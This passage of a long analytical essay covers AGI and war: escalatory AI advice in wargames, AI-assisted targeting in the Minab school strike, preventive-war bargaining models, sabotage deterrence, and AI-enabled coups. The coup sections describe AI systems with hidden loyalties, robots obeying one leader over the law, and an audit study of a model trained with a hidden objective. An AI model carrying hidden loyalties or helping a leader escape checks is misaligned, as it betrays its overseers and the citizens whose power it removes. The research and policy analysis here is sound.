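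The models' answers were also unstable, with all five attempts agreeing on only 43% of the escalation questions. A president would soon dismiss a human adviser who changed his mind about nuclear threats each time he was asked, but a hurried official might ask an AI adviser only once and never learn that its answers vary.

Neither study shows what would happen in a real crisis, where officers would argue with the AI's advice, instruct it differently or ignore it. Both used models older than today's best. It's also unclear whether human players would have been more careful in the same games. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) suggests they might have been. It found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China.

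A more basic limitation is that the experiments don't help decide who should control AGI, because GPT-5.2 would give a foreign ministry the same advice as an army. If AI advisers are too aggressive, giving them to civilians doesn't solve the problem.

### Maven and the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces selected targets with the help of software company Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines intelligence from many sources, identifies the most important targets and helps choose the weapons to use on them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

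On the first day, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 dead and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The school stood on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which Just Security describes as a lawful target. An American analyst had noted changes at the site years before the war, but investigators found that the note went unseen and that the military's computer systems didn't share information, The Decoder reported. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who didn't compare old images with new ones had little reason to doubt that the building was military, according to Semafor's *Humans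 — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

Other reports put more blame on the people in charge. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", even though the warnings appeared in the software they used to prepare targets (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November, but they reportedly mention outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths, and reliance on Palantir's AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026).

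Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision.

These accounts don't really contradict each other, because software can recommend a target based on an old file and a person can approve it without checking the file. It is harder to know whether the same people would have checked if they had been working more slowly. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each target, and that this leads to mistakes.

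A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but several people can work at once, and planners can do much of the checking before a war. If each target needed an hour of fresh review, 125 people could have checked all of them in one eight-hour shift. The US military could easily have staffed that, so the shortage of time seems to be at least partly the result of decisions about staff and priorities. Lawfare argues that the strike was just the kind of mistake the Pentagon had been working to prevent under a 2022 plan, before it scrapped those practices.

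Militaries also made terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on preventing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that copies existing procedures can make the same errors faster. This is decent evidence that a military with more powerful AI could do more harm during a war, unless it also put more effort into checking.

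The evidence that AI made the United States quicker to start the war is much weaker. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "AI-first" strategy in January, about a month before the attack, but there is no public evidence that Maven affected Trump's decision. But Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and number of strikes with victory. If so, they overestimated p, their chance of winning, which is the kind of misjudgement that causes war in the bargaining model.

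The war has gone worse than they expected. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of listed targets. In November Iran was still attacking US forces, and few oil tanker crews dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. But American leaders also overestimated what bombing could achieve in Vietnam, when they had no AI.

### Could AGI make armies more careful?

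The Minab strike also supports the case for better military AI. Comparing recent satellite images of 1,000 sites with old ones is tedious for people but easy for a computer. An AGI could check every proposed target against every map, photograph and analyst's note the military had, and might have noticed the school within seconds. The Decoder writes that AI is supposed to close exactly the gaps the investigation found.

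However, armies would have to want this, and Lewis says they rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers don't supply them. A more precise weapon also doesn't guarantee fewer deaths, because a government may use it more often. If AGI halved the number of civilians killed per strike but the army carried out three times as many strikes, 50% more civilians would die.

Better information could also prevent some wars. In the bargaining model, two governments with accurate estimates of p would agree on each side's chance of winning. This works best if both have good AI. If only A has it, A may know that it would win while B, with worse analysts, remains too confident to make concessions.

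AGI could raise the cost of attacking as well as lower it. Suppose B uses it to build excellent defences against missiles and drones, and this raises A's cost of war from 0.20 to 0.40 without changing the odds. The range of acceptable deals then widens from 0.40 to 0.60, so it takes a bigger misjudgement to cause a war. But good defences also protect an attacker from retaliation. They make peace more likely if the country that wants to keep things as they are has them, and less likely if its aggressive neighbour does. An army with a monopoly on AGI would get both the best defences and the best weapons.

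No army has such a monopoly today. The US military buys its most capable AI from companies that sell similar models to the public. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government acknowledged in a lawsuit that it had used xAI's Grok for strikes on Iran. In Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic says the military was also using the company's model, Claude, extensively in Iran. The Pentagon had already fallen out with Anthropic over the terms of use by then. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, as saying in October that the Pentagon had since replaced Anthropic's AI without any effect on operations. Palantir has an interest in making its systems sound reliable, but if Sankar is right, the Pentagon can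 replace even a leading developer within months.

A military monopoly would therefore need a big change, such as a secret state project or the seizure of the leading companies. The US Army ran such a project, the Manhattan Project, but Congress voted in 1946 to transfer the atomic programme to a civilian commission. The transfer didn't prevent the nuclear arms race, which suggests that civilian control alone offers limited protection.

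### Where the talks on autonomous weapons stand

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human approving each attack. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts landmines and blinding lasers. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. The talks proceed by consensus, so any one member can block an agreement, and Russia and the United States have resisted binding rules.

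Most other governments want to go further. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold additional consultations in New York, where no single country has a veto. The UN secretary-general and the International Committee of the Red Cross had called for a binding treaty by 2026. The proposal with the most support would ban weapons that nobody can use within the laws of war, such as those with unpredictable effects, and regulate the rest. The Geneva group's mandate required it to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

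States agree most on keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying terms, that only people will decide whether to use these weapons. Israel and North Korea have not. The promises still allow AI to write assessments and draw up the options that a president chooses from.

The same gap exists in conventional war. A ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't have applied to the Minab strike if a human approved it, even if that person spent only seconds on the decision. To cover such cases, a treaty would have to specify how much information and time the person approving a strike must have. Inspectors would struggle to enforce this. They can count missiles, but a drone that waits for human approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and an army could turn the first into the second with a software update.

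## Would rivals attack a country about to get AGI first?

A preventive war is one that a country starts because it expects to be much weaker later. If one country was about to become dominant through AGI, its rivals might decide to stop it first. They would only have to think the country might become hostile once nobody could resist it.

War would badly hurt both sides, so the rising country would have good reason to promise restraint, and its rivals would like to believe the promise. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both sides know that the promise will be worthless once the rising country is dominant, a difficulty political scientists call a commitment problem.

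### When attacking beats waiting

In the simple bargaining model of war, each side's chance of winning stays the same. Suppose instead that a rising country, R, would beat a declining country, D, with probability p1 in a war today, but with probability p2 from next year. Every year the two countries divide something worth 1. If they fight, the winner keeps everything for good, and D loses a one-off amount c. D values next year δ times as much as this year, so an income of 1 a year for ever is worth 1/(1 − δ) to D. If δ is 0.9, that is ten years' income.

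If D fights now, it can expect

(1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − c.

If D waits, the most it can get this year is everything, which is worth 1. From next year, R can use its greater strength to demand a share equal to its chance of winning, leaving D with 1 − p2 a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ(1 − p2)/(1 − δ).

D attacks if the first amount is larger. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and simplifying gives the condition for preventive war:

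δ·p2 − p1 > (1 − δ)·c.

Take δ = 0.9, c = 0.2 and p1 = 0.5, and compare a big jump in R's strength with a small rise.

| R's chance of winning next year | δ·p2 − p1 | (1 − δ)·c | Value to D of fighting now | Most D can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.355 | 0.02 | 4.80 | 1.45 |
| 0.55 | −0.005 | 0.02 | 4.80 | 5.05 |

After the small rise, R can keep the peace by letting D have three quarters of the total this year. After the big jump, even giving D everything this year would not make up for leaving it with 5% for ever after. R would have to promise D more in later years, and D has no way to make R keep that promise.

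In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) uses a version in which war permanently destroys a fraction d of whatever the countries are fighting over. The right-hand side then becomes d/(1 − d). If war destroys a fifth, that equals 0.25, so D still attacks before the big jump but not before the small rise.

The shift also has to be fast. If R's chance of winning rose from 0.50 to 0.95 by five percentage points a year, the condition would never hold, because R could concede enough each year to keep D from attacking. Speed matters for AGI because the leading American developers are only about half a year ahead of the Chinese ones. If China got AGI six months after the United States, p2 would jump only if the United States could do something decisive in those six months.

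D also has to expect the shift. Suppose D thinks there is some chance that R's odds will jump to 0.95, and that they will otherwise stay at 0.50. In the version where war does little damage, D attacks if it puts the chance of the jump above about 17%. If war permanently destroys a fifth of the value, that threshold rises to about 74%. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence is more common among influential people in China than in the United States. That scepticism might do more than any treaty to protect American developers from attack, because it makes China less likely to expect the shift.

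### Can a promise of restraint help?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could make a promise not to threaten other countries' survival more believable. It identifies two main obstacles. The gains from dominance might far exceed any penalty the United States could agree to now for breaking its word later. The country's intentions may also change, because a new president can take office every four years and overwhelming power might change the sitting one.

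A public vow would probably not be enough. Governments often make vows credible by risking embarrassment at home if they break them, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained from it. Patell and Guest also consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for how AI models behave, and designing hardware that blocks certain AI capabilities. A rival would still have to believe that the United States couldn't reverse these measures later.

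However, an imperfect promise of restraint may be enough if the rival already has doubts, because the promise only has to keep the rival's fear below the level at which it would attack. Patell and Guest point out that the rival may be unsure whether AI can make any country dominant, whether the United States is close to that point, and whether the United States would use its power to destroy others. If the rival thinks each of these is 80% likely to be true, given the ones before, the chance of all three is about 51%. That is below the 74% that would justify the more destructive war in the example.

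### Would AGI cancel nuclear deterrence?

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which makes preventive war much less attractive. Suppose, in Powell's version, that δ is 0.9, the odds are even today, and R is certain to win any war from next year on. D then attacks only if war would destroy less than about 29% of the value. The limit is this low because war next year would also hurt R, so R would give D a decent share to avoid it.

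If AGI also lets R disarm D without suffering any damage, R could take everything next year, and D would prefer any war today that destroyed less than 80%. Speaking of anybody's chance of winning a nuclear war is a stretch, but the comparison shows that a nuclear power has much more reason to attack if it expects to lose its deterrent.

James Fearon, who devised the simple bargaining model, doubts that rivals would attack. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that this would require AGI to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all the other side's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at almost the same moment, and nobody could rehearse it. Suppose there are 200 weapons, each attack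 has a 99% chance of success, and failures are unrelated. The chance of destroying all 200 is then only about 13%. Even at 99.9% per weapon, there is almost a one in five chance that at least one survives.

Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't make a country safe, Fearon argues, because a rival could smuggle bombs across the border or hide them near ports. He compares this to drug smuggling, which governments fail to stop despite great efforts. A modest nuclear force can be enough to deter an invasion, as in North Korea's case. If Fearon is right, a country without AGI could still defend its most important interests later, so it has little reason to start a catastrophic war now.

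His argument depends partly on the other side having time to respond. More decoys and better-hidden submarines take years to build, and an intelligence explosion might take months. But the attacker would also need huge numbers of sensors and missiles, which AGI can't produce without factories. I think a surprise in software is a more serious risk than one in hardware, since an AI might find a way into a country's nuclear communications without building anything. Fearon proposes disconnecting these systems from outside networks much more thoroughly, which governments could start doing now.

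Leaders may attack even if their fears have no technical basis, because their decisions depend on what they believe AGI can do, as Karl Mueller stresses in another chapter of the same volume. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless computing project. But they think either might risk war if the rival's AI was clearly going through an intelligence explosion, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Experts disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* at the low end of the range.

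### Sabotaging the project instead

A government that was afraid of nuclear war could still try to sabotage its rival's AI project. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, based *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) on this idea. They expected states to use cyberattacks or, if necessary, missiles to disable any project that threatened to give a rival control of the world. They thought states that understood this would be too afraid to seek dominance.

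They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which each side's ability to retaliate stops the other from launching nuclear weapons. In MAIM, by contrast, the attack is supposed to come before the rival has done any harm. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states would probably make such threats anyway, and that the right measures could turn them into stable deterrence. For example, governments could put data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

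Part of this has good theoretical support. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises work by Monteiro and Alexandre Debs showing that most large, fast shifts in power come from military investment, not ordinary economic growth. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the country planning it expects an attack and doesn't invest, so there is no war. For a preventive war to happen, rivals must therefore be uncertain about what the country is doing.

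AI projects are hard to observe. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a government counting chips and data centres could miss a better algorithm, or mistake a new cloud service for a bid for superintelligence. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that needed much less hardware than its American competitors. The problem has probably got worse since then, if algorithms now contribute more to progress than compute does, as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan reports.

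China may also find it easier to monitor American AI projects than the United States does to monitor Chinese ones. IAPS expects China to be able to follow technical developments inside American projects because American security is too weak to prevent it. Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate, according to AI Frontiers. If so, the United States would be more likely than China to attack because of a false alarm, or to miss a real breakthrough.

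Even a government that could observe everything its rival did wouldn't know when to act. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, accepts the basic picture of rivalry but argues that MAIM's red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. If the line is AI speeding up AI research, Anthropic has probably crossed it already, judging by METR's assessment, and no foreign government has bombed the company. A line based on military use would be no clearer, because the same model can write business software and find weaknesses in an enemy's computers.

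Limited sabotage might also not achieve much. If the leader is six months ahead and an attack delays it by three, it is still three months ahead and now knows it is under attack. The rival would have to strike again or do much more damage, and a large missile attack on American data centres would look like the start of a war. A secret cyberattack might seem safer for the rival, and Mueller points out that the threat of retaliation is a weak deterrent when the victim can't tell who attacked. Spying makes this worse, since the access a spy needs to watch a project may also let a saboteur destroy it.

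### The American nuclear monopoly

The nearest historical test is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. American leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build its own, so the United States was in the position of D. Some people proposed using the advantage before it disappeared. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy a potential enemy's ability to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons.

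President Truman's government did not attack the Soviet Union. NSC 68, a 1950 strategy review, rejected preventive war partly because many Americans would find it repugnant, and partly because nuclear strikes alone probably wouldn't make the Soviet Union surrender. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe.

The nuclear monopoly didn't even let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union, which blockaded West Berlin in 1948 despite having no bomb. The monopoly ended in August 1949 with the first Soviet test, which the CIA had judged a month earlier would most probably come in mid-1953. Soviet spies had stolen the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet device was essentially a copy.

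This is encouraging, but one case can't show that a preventive war will never happen. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States joined Israel in attacking Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of these countries had nuclear weapons when they were attacked. This suggests that a country without a nuclear deterrent would be in more danger of attack than China or the United States if it got close to AGI first.

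It is also unclear how well nuclear history applies to AI. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In 2024, a US congressional commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to get AGI, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks the comparison is a useful warning against giving single individuals enormous responsibility. But a president who launches nuclear weapons kills people directly, while an AI executive releases a product to the public that other people may later misuse.

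This difference affects how long a monopoly might last. Even with a stolen design, the Soviet Union needed years to build reactors and produce plutonium. A country that stole a trained model could run it on computers it already had. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that AI companies generally reach only level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and that only the highest level would reliably keep out the best-equipped states. Stealing AGI would take far fewer resources than fighting over it, so a rival would have less reason to attack.

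On the other hand, AGI could help design better AGI, which atomic bombs couldn't do for themselves. If this began an intelligence explosion, a few months' monopoly might be worth more than the four years the United States had with the atomic bomb. Other countries might also not notice when the explosion began, whereas American aircraft detected radioactive traces of the Soviet test within days.

### Does racing make an attack more likely?

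The main argument for racing is that an authoritarian state might otherwise get AGI first. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies getting AGI before authoritarian states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival would be at stake. An authoritarian government with a lasting advantage could end free elections far beyond its borders, and it might never lose power. If the United States slowed down alone, it might make this outcome more likely without making anybody safer. Someone who accepts this argument could reasonably tolerate a somewhat greater risk of war.

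In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply that the assumptions behind this argument also make racing very dangerous. If AGI would give the winner a decisive military advantage, and states will do almost anything to survive, then the country that is behind has a strong reason to attack before the race ends. If AGI wouldn't give such an advantage, losing would be much less terrible. This is a good objection to racing for total dominance, but a country might still want to be first for smaller economic or military gains that wouldn't frighten rivals into war.

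Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare the case for racing to a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries each get a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. To allow for war and other catastrophes, they then lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both race. Racing is still the better choice, because a country that stays out while the other races gets 0. So the danger of a race doesn't by itself show that a country should stay out of one.

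The answer changes if racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, for example because the lone racer would face sabotage or lose control of its own AI. Suppose the payoff from racing alone drops from 4 to 2. A country should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can each race or pause, and also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

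A lot therefore depends on what China would do. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, a visible American race could prompt China to start racing, though American restraint might give away the lead if they are wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of those colleagues, concede in *Against racing to AGI* that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race. But they consider such certainty implausible and think cooperation or deterrence could change the opponent's choice.

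Suppose racing would cut the chance of lasting authoritarian domination from 20% to 10% but raise the chance of nuclear war from 2% to 7%. Leaving other risks aside, racing would be worth it only if domination were more than half as bad as nuclear war. People who agree on these made-up probabilities could still disagree about that. But the assumed 10-point drop in the chance of domination is hard to justify while the United States is several months ahead, since the country could probably give up part of that lead without losing all of it.

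Sarah Kreps argues in the 2025 volume that faster and more open development could make war less likely, because the greatest danger lies in a long period when nobody knows what their rivals' AI can do. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks the pressure to go fast leads developers to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends heavily on openness, which a government would probably give up first in a serious race.

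A race could also worsen the dispute over Taiwan and its chip factories. Blockading the island would be a poor way to stop an American project a few months from success, because the chips already in its data centres would keep working. A blockade would make more sense to a government that expected the race to last for years. A crisis that began for other reasons would also be harder to settle if both sides thought control of the island would determine who got AGI.

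A leader can make an attack less tempting without giving up its lead. RAND researchers propose making the AI industry more resilient, so that an attacker would gain less from hitting it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) recommends giving countries outside the leading project major benefits from AGI and credible assurances about their sovereignty. In the model, D attacks because it expects to be left with 5% forever. If the leader gave D something that couldn't be taken back, such as a copy of the AI, D would have less to fear from waiting, but the leader would have less of a monopoly.

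## Could one government with AGI escape the checks that restrain it?

A government that got AGI without provoking a war would still have to govern its own people, and governments today need many people's help to do that. Soldiers and police enforce orders, officials carry out policies, and workers pay much of the tax revenue. Any of them can refuse, delay or leave. Courts and parliaments also depend on these people, since a judge who rules against a president has no troops and needs others to act on the ruling.

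On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament building. Many moved slowly, and one commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the legislators out and that he hadn't done it. Within about three hours, 190 legislators had reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it partly credited the quick vote to protesters and to the reluctance of soldiers and police. Robots programmed to obey the president might have cleared the chamber before anyone could vote.

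### Why soldiers wait to see who is winning

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect it to. Few officers want to fight their colleagues, so most back whichever side they think will win. This is why plotters seize a broadcasting station and announce that they have already won. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes another of Singh's examples in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The plotters call the senior commanders together, tell them that everybody in the room supports the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others support it.

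This is a coordination game, in which the best choice for each person depends on what the others do. Suppose that ending up on the losing side costs an officer L, and that betraying the constitution costs m in conscience. If the officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability q, joining it costs (1 − q)L + m on average, and staying loyal costs qL. The officer therefore joins only if

q > 1/2 + m/(2L).

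An officer who doesn't care about the constitution joins once the coup looks more likely than not to succeed. If betraying the constitution would feel half as bad as ending up on the losing side, the officer joins only if the coup looks more than 75% likely to succeed. If it would feel just as bad, the officer never joins.

Officers' beliefs about q can change very quickly. Imagine an army of 100 units whose commanders will each join a coup only after seeing 20 other units join. Nobody goes first, so there is no coup, even if all 100 commanders dislike the government. But if 20 units are already committed, the other 80 follow. A minority can therefore take over a country whose army would mostly have preferred the old government.

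In established democracies, most officers respect the constitution and expect their colleagues to do the same, so m is high and q is close to zero. Coups have been common elsewhere. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. Controlling the news has probably become harder since then. Plotters in Turkey took over the state broadcaster in 2016, but President Erdoğan appeared on a private channel by video call and asked people to go into the streets, and the coup had collapsed by morning.

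Elected leaders can also take power gradually, by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists until nobody is left to stop them. Political scientists call this an executive coup. Davidson thinks established democracies are much less resistant to executive coups than to military ones, and gives the example of Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades but was widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020. An executive coup still needs many helpers, and the leader has to offer them an ideology or at least a plausible excuse, which rules out the most brazen moves.

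### How AI could replace the helpers

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently advanced AI would make these helpers unnecessary. They mean AI that is better than top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They calculate that if AI became as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a leading company could run between one and ten billion copies. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. The figure depends heavily on the assumed efficiency, but even if AI needed a thousand times as much compute, the company would have the equivalent of at least 5 million workers, more than the civilian workforce of the US federal government.

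The first danger they describe is an AI workforce that is loyal to one person. This could happen without a plot. In one of their scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes follow the head of state's illegal orders.

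The head of state would have a respectable argument for making military robots obey him or her, because presidents have the authority to command armies. Davidson suspects that current American law might even allow the military to program robots to follow only the president's instructions. Training the robots to follow the law instead might not settle whom they should obey in a constitutional crisis, because the president and the legislature may each claim that the law is on their side. If the robots always accepted the supreme court's interpretation, the judges could use them to stage a coup. If the robots relied on their own judgment, the army would have to accept that they would sometimes refuse orders.

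AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the institution that uses them while working for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely beneficiary would be an executive at a leading AI company, though it could also be an official or a foreign government. It would be very hard today to give a major model a hidden loyalty without coworkers noticing. It would become easier if AI took over most of the research, because fewer people would be watching and each generation of AI could pass the loyalty on to the next one it helped to build.

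Such a loyalty would be less worrying if auditors could detect it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), four teams investigated a model that the researchers had trained to pursue a hidden aim. Three teams discovered the aim. The fourth failed, but it could only query the model and had no access to its inner workings or training data. This result is encouraging for auditors with full access, but the model was far less capable than the AI in the coup report, and it had no help from a more advanced AI in hiding its aim.

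The third danger is that a few people have exclusive access to the most capable AI. If everyone had similar AI, the president's opponents could use it to expose a plot or plan a response. But companies already use models for months before selling them, and Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first about the cryptographic weaknesses their models had found. Inside a company or government project, senior people could demand unrestricted access for themselves while limiting everyone else's on security grounds. If AI then replaced the researchers, almost nobody else would know what the best models could do.

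The report predicted that rising costs would reduce the number of frontier developers, but several companies still have similar capabilities. A government could still create one dominant project by merging the companies or taking them over. That may now be the more likely way for one person to get exclusive access to frontier AI, and it would give control of the AI to people who already control an army.

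These dangers make each other worse. A leader with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to check whether the army's robots were loyal enough for a coup. An executive whose AI researchers were openly loyal could have them build hidden loyalties into the models sold to the army.

### From a loyal machine to a military coup

The most direct route is for a head of state or general to order military robots to seize the capital. In the formula above, a robot that always obeys has no conscience and no fear of losing, so it joins the coup whatever its chance of success. Davidson thinks a robot army making up 10% of the forces might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during the crisis. In the army of 100 units, the plotters would have their 20 committed units from the start, and the remaining human commanders might then join for the usual reasons.

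Someone outside the chain of command could do the same with robots that were secretly loyal to them. Hackers with much better AI than the defenders might also take over some of the army's robots and disable others. Even an army with thousands of different systems might be vulnerable if one company's AI had designed most of them in a hurry, because many might share the same weaknesses.

All of these routes require the army to have widely deployed fully autonomous weapons. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes another that doesn't, in which somebody secretly builds a new force. A president might hide it in the military budget as a personal guard, and automated factories would have no workers to reveal it. But the factories would be as hard to hide as a company's secret weapons programme.

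Automation might prevent some coups too. In a country where generals regularly overthrow elected governments, robots that only the elected government could control would take away the generals' main means of seizing power. But they would also give more power to the head of government, who in established democracies is already a greater danger to democracy than the army.

### How an elected leader could do it slowly

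A head of state could carry out a coup without military robots. In one scenario in the report, a head of state puts all frontier AI development under a new agency and keeps the best models for himself. They help him win elections by landslides, find legal ways around the constitution and choose which opponents to prosecute. He then uses them to carry out a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power and declares an emergency. By the time he dissolves the legislature, nobody can stop him.

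The less dramatic parts of this scenario are the most believable. Governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff. The US tax authority, for example, audits fewer than one in a hundred individual tax returns. With cheap AI labour it could audit them all, and a president could then decide whose mistakes to punish. Every prosecution might be legally sound, which would make it hard for a court to object.

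AI could also replace the officials who would have leaked the list of targets or refused to work on it. Davidson and colleagues worry most about this happening in bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. Today, a president who fires thousands of officials soon has trouble running the government, but that would no longer be a reason to keep them if AI could do their work.

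It is less clear how much superhuman political advice would help. Opposition parties can buy advice from the same AI companies unless the leader prevents it, and voters may dislike a president for reasons that no campaign can change. The AI industry's failures in the 2026 midterms suggest that money and good technology don't guarantee votes. In the scenario, the leader's advantage comes mainly from denying comparable AI to everyone else. Opponents would probably notice this and fight it early, while they still had the power.

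### A state that no longer needs its workers

A government could also become less accountable without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose some of their ability to withhold cooperation. The changes also reinforce each other, since companies that employ fewer people have more money to lobby for rules that let them employ fewer still. Kulveit and colleagues think even leaders could eventually lose control, because a leader who ignored the AI's advice would fall behind one who followed it.

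In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine worry that a government funded by AI would lose its selfish reason to look after its citizens, and they compare it to a government funded by oil. Relying on AI revenue would be a big change for the United States. Individual income and payroll taxes brought in more than four fifths of federal revenue in 2024, according to the Congressional Budget Office, and most of that was tax on people's pay.

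Political scientists have debated for decades whether oil has this effect. Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he accounted for income and other factors. He suggested that oil revenue let governments tax people less, which reduced the pressure to represent them, and that these governments also spent more on repression.

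Countries with oil differ from other countries in many ways, so Kevin Tsui studied how countries changed after discovering it. In *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011), he estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, left a country's level of democracy, thirty years later, almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed individual countries over much longer periods, often starting before the countries produced any oil. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Many oil states had been undemocratic all along.

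Jørgen Andersen and Ross then re-examined their data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil had not held back democracy while foreign companies kept most of the profits. It began to do so after the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry and the money went to them. If the same is true of AI, only governments that get a large share of the profits will become less accountable, so Drago and Laine's worry applies mainly to countries that own AI companies or tax them heavily. A country that only buys foreign AI might instead have too little revenue.

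There is also stronger evidence that oil keeps dictators in power than that it turns democracies into dictatorships. Norway, for example, remained a democracy when it became rich from oil. The comparison between oil and AI is therefore less alarming for countries with well-established elections, where voters could demand a share of AI revenue while they still had some economic power.

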